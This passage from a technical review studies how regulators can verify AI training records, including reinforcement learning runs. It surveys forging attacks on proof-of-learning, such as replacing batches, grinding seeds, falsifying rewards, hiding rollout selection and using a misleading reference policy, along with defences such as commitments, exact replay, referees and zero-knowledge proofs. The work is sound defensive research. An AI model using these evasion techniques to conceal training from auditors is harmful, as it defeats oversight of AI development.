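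$$N = \frac{\log(1/3)}{\log(1-P)}, \qquad P = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{(1-c)^2E^2}$$

attempts. Suppose the cost of honest runs has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its mean, and the prover wants a transcript at half price. Then P = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and N is about 27. Luck is therefore an expensive way to get a cheap transcript, but the bound does not cover cleverer methods.

Even a proof that no c-cheap method exists would not be enough for a regulator, because it would not rule out forgeries that require more resources than training.

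### Replacing the data in a true record

A developer who holds the true checkpoints can keep them and lie only about the batches. This is data forging. In the notation used earlier, a forged batch $B'_t$ has to satisfy

$$\|W_{t+1} - U(W_t, B'_t, M)\| \le \epsilon$$

at every step where the prover replaced the original batch. The replay starts and ends at genuine checkpoints, so the verifier sees updates of normal size and models that improve at a normal rate.

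Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to guess whether it was trained on a particular example. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forging to produce a transcript that omits the example, which a developer could use to deny having trained on it. For each training step, their method samples 200 batches without the disputed example and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to that of the real batch. The method builds on earlier work by Thudi and colleagues but is more than a thousand times faster because it reuses forged batches across examples.

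They report valid forgeries for at least 98.8 per cent of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent in CIFAR-10. They counted a forgery as valid if the model computed from the forged batches had almost the same weights as the original and membership tests gave the same answers on both models. They did not require the difference in weights to be as small as hardware noise, though a verifier who replays the record might.

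The method fails on outliers. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, where the gradient from one example is always a multiple of that example. If all the other examples lie in some subspace and the disputed one lies outside it, no other single example can give the same gradient. Long records of an agent operating software look unlike most web text, so a developer trying to hide reinforcement learning inside an ordinary dataset would probably find it hard to replace them with batches of existing web text, though nobody has measured how hard.

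### How close a forgery can come

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared forging errors with the noise in an honest replay, which the earlier work had not done. They trained four classifiers, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and film reviews. They replayed each record ten times and then tried to forge it.

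With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, replay errors were no larger than about $10^{-6}$. Training in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16 raised them by up to three orders of magnitude. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest replay error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times the largest replay error in bfloat16 training. An informed verifier would catch all of these forgeries.

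Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, because the other examples dominate the average gradient. In bfloat16, with one example replaced in a batch of 100, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the noise. At other points in training, and in other formats, it could be nearly 100,000 times as large. Forging worked best for examples that the model already handled well, because their small gradients contribute little to the update. But a forger has to remove the example every time it comes up, including early in training, when its gradient is large.

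These results assume that the verifier knows how much noise to expect. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier that measures errors of $10^{-8}$ on its own graphics card, an RTX 4090, and adopts that as its tolerance. If an honest prover used a Tesla V100, the replay could differ by up to $10^{-6}$, and the verifier would reject the record. Loosening the tolerance would make forgery easier. Baluta and colleagues would allow no error. They prove that existing forging methods cannot reproduce a gradient exactly, but checking a record this way requires the original hardware and software.

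Suliman and colleagues then asked whether an exact forgery is possible in principle. For a fully connected network and a batch of one, they prove that it is not, because two different examples never give the same gradient. For larger batches it can be. If each example has d features, the batch has b examples and the first hidden layer has $d_1$ units, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

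$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

The left side of the inequality is the number of values the forger can change, and the right side is the number of equations the changes must satisfy. With MNIST images (d = 784), a batch of 32 and 8 hidden units, the forger can change 25,088 values and must satisfy only 6,528 equations. The inequality can hold only if the batch has more examples than the first hidden layer has units.

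However, almost none of these solutions are valid images. They contain fractional pixel values or values outside the range 0 to 255, so the verifier can reject them immediately. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a solution that is a valid image, and conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a related bound for single data points. The volume of points whose gradient matches the original within ε is at most of order $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where d is again the dimension of the data and r is the number of directions in which the gradient hardly changes. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 10, the bound is of order $10^{-10}$, so a forger who samples at random will almost never find such a point. The paper makes an exception for data engineered for the purpose.

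### Commitments and penalties

The simplest defense against made-up data is to have the prover commit to all its batches when it submits the proof, as Fang and colleagues recommend. A thief then has to prepare data for the whole record before seeing which steps the verifier picks. This does not stop the infinitesimal update attack, which works as well with random data as with any other.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two defences against their own attack. The verifier could use a tighter tolerance late in training, when honest replay errors are smaller, but they note that the thief could then space the later checkpoints more closely. The prover could also supply a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. They consider this second defence sound, but the overhead would be overwhelming.

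*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has an easier goal. It proposes a blockchain that pays people for training models instead of solving useless puzzles. Such a system can miss some cheating as long as cheating is unprofitable. The prover trains with random seeds assigned by the protocol, and the verifier replays a random selection of stages. Because the verifier knows the seeds, it doesn't need the generous tolerance that earlier attacks exploited. Different machines may still round differently, so the paper proposes enforcing high numerical precision and keeping a very small tolerance.

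Verification takes little computation relative to training. For a run of E epochs, the overhead is a fraction of order (log E)/E, or 1/E if the prover puts down a deposit comparable to its reward. The protocol also hides rewards for verifiers to find, to stop them from approving work without checking it.

To simplify the reasoning, suppose a run has 200 epochs and the verifier replays 10 chosen at random. A prover who fakes one epoch saves 0.5 per cent of the computation and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If the penalty is more than a tenth of the cost of the run, the prover loses on average. A prover who fakes 20 epochs saves 10 per cent of the computation but has about a two-in-three chance of being caught.

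This works because the prover gains only the computation it saves, which is small and known. A developer who hides a forbidden kind of training may gain a great deal from a single epoch while saving no computation. With the same checks, a regulator would need a penalty of more than 20 times what that epoch was worth to the developer, and even that would not deter a developer indifferent to penalties. Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee for rational provers and say that malicious ones call for additional safeguards.

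### When the prover writes the data anyway

None of the forging experiments above used a reinforcement learning transcript. Zhang, Fang, Kong and their colleagues attacked image classifiers, and Suliman and colleagues added classifiers for tables and short texts. Zhao and colleagues present their design as applying to any stochastic optimisation, which would cover the gradient steps of reinforcement learning. The rest of this section works out what changes for reinforcement learning by reasoning from the form of the policy gradient, not from experiments.

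In supervised learning, a verifier can treat strange data as evidence of forgery. It can compare the declared images with a public dataset or reject pixel values that no camera produces. In reinforcement learning, the prover's own model generates the batch during the run, so the verifier has no outside original to compare it with. Honest rollouts can also contain repetition, failed attempts and odd wording. The verifier can still check that a rollout consists of valid tokens, but passing this check is only weak evidence that the declared policy produced it.

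Small updates are also weaker evidence of forgery in reinforcement learning. Suliman and colleagues remark that the tiny learning rate in the infinitesimal update attack might make a verifier suspicious. But a reinforcement learning update can be small in honest training, for example when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward and their advantages are zero. Zhang and colleagues had to alter images to make the gradient vanish like this.

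The scaled tolerance of Fang and colleagues needs an adjustment for this case. It requires the replay error to be strictly below a limit proportional to the update, so it rejects an honest update of exactly zero, where the error and the limit are both zero. Very small updates could also fail if the hardware noise is about as large as they are. The successful test with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual is encouraging, but it used an image classifier.

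Advantages give the prover another degree of freedom. An advantage can be any real number and multiplies the gradient of the whole rollout, whereas a label in image classification only names one class. If nobody checks the advantages, a prover can choose both the rollouts and the weight each one receives in the update. The verifier can stop the prover from choosing advantages freely by recalculating them from the rewards.

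### Six choices in an honest run

A developer that follows its declared method exactly still makes choices that shape the training data. If the transcript doesn't specify one of these choices, the developer could use it to support a false claim.

**Prompts.** Developers routinely drop prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. A prover could select prompts that favour one kind of behaviour and claim to have trained on a neutral sample of tasks. To rule this out, the prover can commit before the run to the full list of prompts and the rule for selecting from it. If the rule depends on how well the policy performs, the verifier also has to re-measure that performance.

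A prover can understate the number of rollouts. A transcript might show eight for a prompt when the prover drew 64. If the policy solves the task 5 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one success is 34 per cent in eight attempts and 96 per cent in 64. The false transcript would therefore make the policy look more capable than it was, and it would understate the computation used in training. To prevent this, the protocol can number the attempts in advance and require an entry for every number.

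**Which rollouts to keep.** Selection can make reinforcement learning look like ordinary training. Suppose the prover keeps a rollout y with probability k(y), discards the rest, and takes a plain training step on what remains, with no rewards in the record. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)]$ be the overall chance that it keeps a rollout. The average direction of the step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept } y}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \nabla_\theta \log Z$$

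Training on only the rollouts that a rule keeps is a policy gradient with that rule as the reward. In the earlier example, where the policy answers 56 half the time, keeping only the correct answers gives a gradient of ½, the same as an ordinary step on the text "56". Checking individual rollouts would not reveal the selection, because the policy did generate each one. If the prover has declared a reinforcement learning run, it can commit to every rollout as it is generated, before scoring, and the verifier can then reapply the rule to the full set. If the prover claims that no reinforcement learning took place, it will not have recorded the discarded rollouts, and the verifier has to ask where the training text came from.

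**Random seeds.** A prover can record its seeds truthfully and still have chosen them for the outputs they produce. In the arithmetic example, the policy improved only if its two draws differed. By trying different seeds, the prover can control whether the draws differ at each step, then claim the result was chance. If the policy gives a particular output once in a thousand attempts on average, a prover that tries a thousand seeds has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

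Assigned seeds, like those in the protocol of Zhao and colleagues, remove this choice. But the seed should not depend only on the checkpoint's hash, because the prover could change the checkpoint by less than the tolerance and get a different seed. A safer method is for the verifier to supply a random value after the prover has committed to the checkpoint. The prover could still complete several runs and disclose only the one it likes best, so it would also have to register each run before starting it.

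**Responses from the environment.** Web pages, tools and users supply part of each rollout. Training does not usually teach the policy to produce this text, but everything the policy writes afterwards depends on it. A prover could insert a hint or a finished solution into a tool's response and claim that the policy found the answer by using the tool normally. If the environment is a self-contained program, the prover can commit to a copy and the verifier can rerun the same actions on it. A live website may have changed by then, so the verifier needs a record that someone other than the prover made and signed during the rollout.

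**Rewards.** A prover could report false rewards to claim that it had trained for correct code when it had trained for some other trait. A verifier can check rewards from a fixed scoring rule by rerunning the rule. If a trained judge model gave the rewards, the verifier also needs the judge's committed weights and a tolerance for noise in the scores. A verifier cannot rerun human ratings. If the raters signed their scores, the signatures would show that the prover had not changed them, but not that the raters had followed the declared instructions.

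The verifier needs to supply the seeds and also check that the set of rollouts is complete. With only one of these checks, the prover can still choose its data, either by discarding the rollouts it dislikes or by trying a thousand seeds and submitting every rollout from the one it prefers.

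## Protocols that require exact agreement instead of a tolerance

Zhang and colleagues' altered-image attack and the infinitesimal update attack both rely on a verifier who accepts a replay that is close to the record. If the replay has to match the record bit for bit, an invented checkpoint fails as soon as the verifier replays the segment that leads to it. Requiring exact agreement does not expose invented checkpoints in segments that nobody replays, or prevent a prover from picking convenient prompts and seeds.

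It also lets the two sides compare hashes instead of weights, which hardware noise otherwise prevents.

Rounding makes exact agreement difficult. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics card divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and different models of card divide it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights from repeated runs on one type of card, but runs on different types diverged even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

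### Retraining with a log of rounding decisions

The protocol is for a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company added data or stopped early. The client asks a verifier to train the model again from the start, and the two results should be identical.

To get identical results on different cards, the prover and verifier both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Most differences between cards lie in the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally, a value falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the two cards round it in opposite directions. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

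For example, when rounding to whole numbers, the prover's card might compute 2.4999 and the verifier's 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The prover has logged that it rounded down, so the verifier also rounds down to 2. But the prover must not log a direction for values that are already close to a whole number. If its card computed 2.9999 and it logged "up", a verifier whose card computed 3.0001 would round up to 4. The prover therefore logs a direction only when a value is farther than a set threshold from a rounded number.

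Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three types of Nvidia card.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Prover's time, relative to ordinary training | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Verifier's time, relative to ordinary training | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
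| Compressed rounding log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Values the verifier had to correct per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The strictest form of proof-of-learning requires saving the model's weights at every step, which for GPT-2 would take 2.78 GB per step. The logs are still wasteful, because the verifier uses only about two dozen of the many millions of decisions in each one. Predicting which decisions the verifier will use would eliminate most of the storage, but nobody has found a way to do this yet.

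### Finding the disputed step

If the final weights differ, the verifier has to convince a third party, such as a judge, who lacks the resources to retrain the model. During training, both sides hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, the structure that Choi and colleagues suggested for datasets. Each hash depends on all the checkpoints below it. If the two top hashes match, all the checkpoints match and the audit ends.

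Suppose that each tree covers 1,024 checkpoints and that the prover first departed from the agreed procedure just before checkpoint 700. The two sides start at the top and always compare the left half of the remaining range:

| Comparison | Checkpoints under the hash | Same? | Where the first difference lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | no | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | yes | 641–768 |
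| 4 | 641–704 | no | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | no | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 700 |

Ten comparisons are enough because the run has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checkpoints, and a run with a million would need 20. The judge then loads checkpoint 699, which both sides accept, and repeats the training up to checkpoint 700. With a checkpoint every five steps, the judge repeats five of the run's 5,120 steps. A prover who refuses to reveal a hash during the search fails the audit.

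The protocol needs at least one honest verifier who can see the weights and data and has enough computing power to repeat the whole run. The rounding log also gives the prover a little freedom. If the prover knows which GPU the verifier will use and finds n values where its logged choice would change the result, it can pick among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk. Models trained on different types of GPU ended about 1.1 units apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order, so a client who would accept any order has little reason to worry about the rounding.

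### A referee between competing providers

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a trusted verifier. The client gives the same job to two or more computing providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. Canetti and colleagues proposed this scheme, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs in 2013. *Verde* adapts it to neural networks, where a single training step can be too large for the referee to repeat.

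The dispute has two phases. The providers first narrow it down to one training step. They compare the hashes of the N checkpoints each has kept, rerun only the interval where the hashes first differ, save N finer checkpoints within it, and repeat. N is below 100, so they send all the hashes at once instead of using binary search. The share of the run that they have to repeat is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

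or about 5 per cent for N = 20 and 1 per cent for N = 100. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes and the 100 a few terabytes.

Then they narrow the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. Each provider lists every operation of the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ and decides as follows:

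- If the providers name different operations, the referee looks up which one the client's model calls for.
- If they used different inputs, each must show that its input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which they agree. Only an honest provider can.
- If they started from the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee runs the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

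Verde needs exact agreement between honest providers who may own different hardware, so its library of reproducible operators, RepOps, fixes the order of additions. When multiplying matrices, RepOps computes many entries of the product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a set order. This removes the need for rounding logs. Arun and colleagues also object that those logs rely on differences between cards staying within the extra digits of the higher precision, which nothing guarantees.

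The fixed order slows training because it leaves part of the card idle. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 card with 40 GB of memory and 374 per cent longer on a T4 with 16 GB. The much smaller DistilBERT took 258 per cent longer on the T4 and 312 per cent longer on the A100. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, took 126 per cent longer. These tests all used 32-bit arithmetic on a single card, whereas large developers train in 16-bit formats on thousands of cards. Arun and colleagues leave multi-card training to future work.

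The client has to trust that at least one provider is honest, because if all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. In a regulatory setting, where the developer trains its own model, the second provider would presumably have to be the regulator or someone acting for it, at the full cost of the run.

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since put it to use, though not for training. Its *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Verde and RepOps run in Judge, a service that lets outsiders verify evaluations by AI models. For training, Gensyn also suggests a variant that needs less computation, in which a verifier repeats one randomly chosen interval and a large penalty deters cheating. Like the incentive scheme of Zhao and colleagues, this works only if provers are rational.

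### Proofs that reveal neither weights nor data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the calculation or involve a second provider, but the proof takes a long time to make. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier on 16 images. Their method took 6 seconds.

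Recent work extends training proofs to language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves most of the weights fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that rules out swapped training examples, skipped or reordered updates, and altered settings, without revealing the examples or gradients. VeriLoRA, presented in 2026, takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how to fold the proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run.

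These systems replace the GPU's arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the hardware ran. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore holds only up to approximation tolerances. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training also usually make the training procedure public, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

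*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid both problems. It covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

1. Before the run, the prover publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a full description of one training step. The description itself stays secret.
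2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the run, the prover's cards hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the prover publishes the hashes in a chain.
4. A device on the cables between the servers hashes the traffic. Without this independent record, the prover could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
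5. After the prover can no longer change the chain, the verifier reveals which steps and values it wants to check. It committed to the random seed for this selection before training, so neither side can adjust its choices.
6. The prover reruns those calculations and produces a proof that the sampled values match the published hashes and follow from the declared operations.

The proof covers the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that the cards used, including the rounding. It covers only a random sample of the multiplications, because covering all of them would take far too much computation. If a fraction f of the values in one result is wrong, k samples all miss the error with probability $(1-f)^k$. For f = 1 per cent and k = 4,605, that is about $10^{-20}$.

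The chance of missing a false *step* is much higher. If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, it misses them all with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the verifier has a 99 per cent chance of missing it with the same sample size.

The verifier must trust the cryptography, the public checking program and the network device. The strongest version uses a device the verifier owns, while a weaker one relies on signed software in the prover's network cards. Neither version observes traffic between cards in the same server. The security analysis also does not cover a device that colludes with the prover.

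### What the 2026 proposal measured and what it estimated

Such verification is possible according to the paper's title, but most of the supporting figures are projections for a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, with 405 billion parameters and an assumed budget of $100 million.

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096, 8.2% for 8,192 | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama with eight H100 cards |
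| Slowdown from hashing | 1.6–3.3% | Prototype, not yet validated on realistic training |
| Slowdown from hashing with better code | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Total slowdown for the prover | about 2–10% | Estimate |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 cards, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimate |

The total is valid only if the result from one server also holds for a cluster of thousands of cards. Large runs often split single layers among several cards, which must then add up their partial results. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the best deterministic setting for this addition cut communication speed by 64 per cent. They expect a purpose-built program to recover the lost speed, but have not built one.

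The slowdown figure also excludes the cost of the proofs. The proof budget is about $326,000 for a mixture of checks, only ten of which cover a complete step. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 per cent of the training budget.

The greatest uncertainty is whether the central proof can be made at all. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that the cards use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of just one million parameters and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle at that size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in May 2026 also treated proofs of training as future research, while proofs of inference were getting faster.

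### Exact agreement and reinforcement learning

None of the three teams tested its protocol on reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their design and list the extensions needed to support it. The analysis below is inferred from how the protocols work.

Exact replay would solve one problem with tolerances. When every rollout in a batch has an advantage of zero, an honest replay gives exactly the recorded weights, so the verifier can accept it. But any other batch whose advantages are all zero would give the same weights, so the match does not show which rollouts the prover used. The prover therefore also has to commit to the batch, as Verde requires through its input hashes.

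Verde's referee settles a dispute about inputs by tracing them to the agreed checkpoint or the client's data. Rollouts are in neither, so the providers would also have to list the operations that generated them, including a pass through the model for every token. Generation would also have to be deterministic, because a tiny difference in one probability can change a token and everything after it. Sharing a seed does not always ensure this. Srivastava and colleagues found that the same seed could give different random numbers on different GPUs when the program requested more than 40,960 at once, so they had to draw the numbers in smaller blocks.

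Exact arithmetic does not guarantee exact agreement when the environment changes. If two honest providers query the same live website an hour apart, they may get different pages and train different models. The referee would then find a disagreement even though neither had cheated. To avoid this, both providers would have to use the same independently signed record of the website's responses.

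## What a transcript of a reinforcement learning run must contain

A reinforcement learning step has more inputs than a step on a fixed dataset, and writing out the loss is the surest way to find them all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list some of these inputs. The others listed below are inferred from the formulas.

### The PPO and GRPO losses

In PPO, a fixed copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a batch of rollouts, and the optimizer then takes one or more gradient steps on that batch. After the first step, the policy in training is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO therefore weights each token by how much more or less likely it has become:

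$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In Lambert's account, the loss for a rollout of $|a|$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. If the token's advantage is positive, its probability has already risen far enough, and the token adds nothing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the probability should have fallen, so the token contributes its full gradient to lower it.

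PPO computes advantages using a critic, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, $A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$, where $R_t$ is the reward the rollout received from that point on and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. The critic trains alongside the policy on a separate loss, the squared error of its predictions.

GRPO has no critic. It samples K rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with each other:

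$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_t \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

The last term of the loss penalizes drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength β. PPO code usually subtracts this penalty from the reward instead, so a transcript must record both the value of β and where the penalty is applied.

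### One update for four rollouts

The earlier policy has a single weight θ and answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 56 or 54, each with probability ½ at θ = 0. In this example, it draws 56, 54, 54 and 56, which earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both ½, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. For simplicity, β is 0 here.

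Suppose the prover changes the third rollout's reward from 0 to 1. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43.

| Answer | Gradient of log-probability | True reward | Advantage | Product | Changed reward | Advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | +0.5 | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.29 |
| 54 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.87 |
| 54 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | **1** | +0.58 | −0.29 |
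| 56 | +0.5 | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.29 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.50** | | | **0.29** |

With a learning rate of 1, the true rewards move θ to 0.50, and the probability of answering 56 rises to 62 per cent. The changed rewards move θ to 0.29, and the probability rises to only 57 per cent.

One false reward changed all four advantages, because each depends on the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A verifier checking a single rollout therefore needs the rewards of every rollout for the same prompt.

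The advantages do not determine the rewards, either. Rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 would also have given advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the transcript has to contain both the rewards and the advantages.

### Why the name of the algorithm is not enough

If all four rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a small constant inside the standard deviation, which makes the advantages zero in that case. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K in the standard deviation would give advantages of ±0.87 in the example and move θ to 0.43. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the standard deviation, which would move θ to 0.25.

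Developers also average the loss in different ways. The formula above averages over the tokens of each rollout first, so a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses a loss that is also called GRPO but averages over all the tokens in the group. In an example by Lambert with answers of four and seven tokens, the first method gives each token in the short answer a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one 0.14, while the second gives every token 0.18. Clipping also varies. DAPO, a GRPO variant described in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), has separate upper and lower bounds.

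A prover that declares only "GRPO" can still choose among several different updates. It can avoid this ambiguity by committing to the code. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the prover commit to the update function in the serialised form that PyTorch and JAX produce for accelerators, which has no hidden state. Each training step leaves a record with short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch, and the protocol replays randomly selected steps with the declared function. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

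Liu and Sharma describe their method mainly for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the update function would have to include the clipping and averaging rules, and the batch would have to include everything else needed to compute the loss.

### What the prover has to record

| Quantity | Who or what produces it | Can the verifier recompute it? | What a false value would let the prover do |
|---|---|---|---|
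| Prompts | The developer's task list and selection rule | Yes, from the committed list and rule | Claim to have trained on other tasks |
| Sampled tokens | The policy | Only by running the policy again | Pass off text from another source as the policy's own |
| Mask showing which tokens the policy wrote | The training code | Yes, from a log of the conversation with the tools | Train on inserted text |
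| Token probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The sampling or training software | Yes, within a tolerance, from the checkpoint | Turn clipping on or off for chosen tokens |
| Rewards | A rule, a model or a person | Depends on the scorer | Claim to have rewarded different behaviour |
| Advantages | The training code | Yes, from the rewards and, in PPO, the critic | Strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of a rollout |
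| Reference policy | An earlier training run | Its outputs, yes; its origin needs a separate proof | Pull the policy towards an undeclared model |
| Critic | A training process parallel to the policy's | Yes, by replaying its updates | Choose the advantages |
| Clipping, filtering and averaging rules | The developer | There is nothing to recompute, so the prover commits to them beforehand | Claim a standard method while using another |
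| Optimizer state | All the earlier updates | Yes, by replaying from an earlier checkpoint | Carry over the effect of undeclared gradients |

The probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ determine which tokens contribute to the gradient. In the clipping example, the probability of a token with a positive advantage rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and the token dropped out of the gradient. If the prover recorded the old probability as 0.60, the ratio would be 1.08 and the token would stay in. Honest records can also differ because, as Lambert points out, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same weights. The transcript must therefore record which program supplied the probabilities and whether the code corrected for the difference.

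The penalty is meant to limit how far the policy moves from the reference, but it also pulls the policy towards whatever model the prover uses as the reference, even when every advantage is zero. With a false reference policy and a large β, a prover could use the penalty to copy the behaviour of an undeclared model and describe the run as reinforcement learning with a cautious penalty.

### Scores that a verifier can recompute

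Rule-based rewards are the easiest to check, if the transcript contains the whole rule. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), the reward for training models on competition mathematics gave 70 per cent of its weight to a correct answer, 15 per cent to the answer's format, 10 per cent to the presence of written-out thinking and 5 per cent to having nothing after the answer. Code checked correctness by putting the answers into a standard form and comparing them as strings, so a verifier needs that code as well.

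The smaller reward components can affect an update as much as correctness does. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt are wrong, but three earn the full 0.30 for presentation and one loses the 0.15 for format. The advantages are +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the other, the same as if three had been correct and the rewards had been 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prover who declared only that it had rewarded correct answers would have omitted the part of the reward that produced this update.

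The committed weights of a trained reward model let the verifier recompute its scores, but they don't establish what the model rewards. A prover might claim to have rewarded helpfulness after training the reward model on preferences for something else. The reward model therefore needs its own proof of training, and so does the model it was trained from. Each extra proof adds a chance that the verifier rejects an honest prover.

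A critic needs the same kind of proof, but it changes during the run, so the prover has to save the critic's weights and optimizer state along with the policy's. This roughly doubles the storage if the two networks are the same size. Some implementations also limit how far the critic's predictions can move from those it made when the policy generated the rollouts, so the transcript must include the old predictions too. Each critic update is an ordinary regression step, which a verifier can replay once the rollouts and rewards are fixed.

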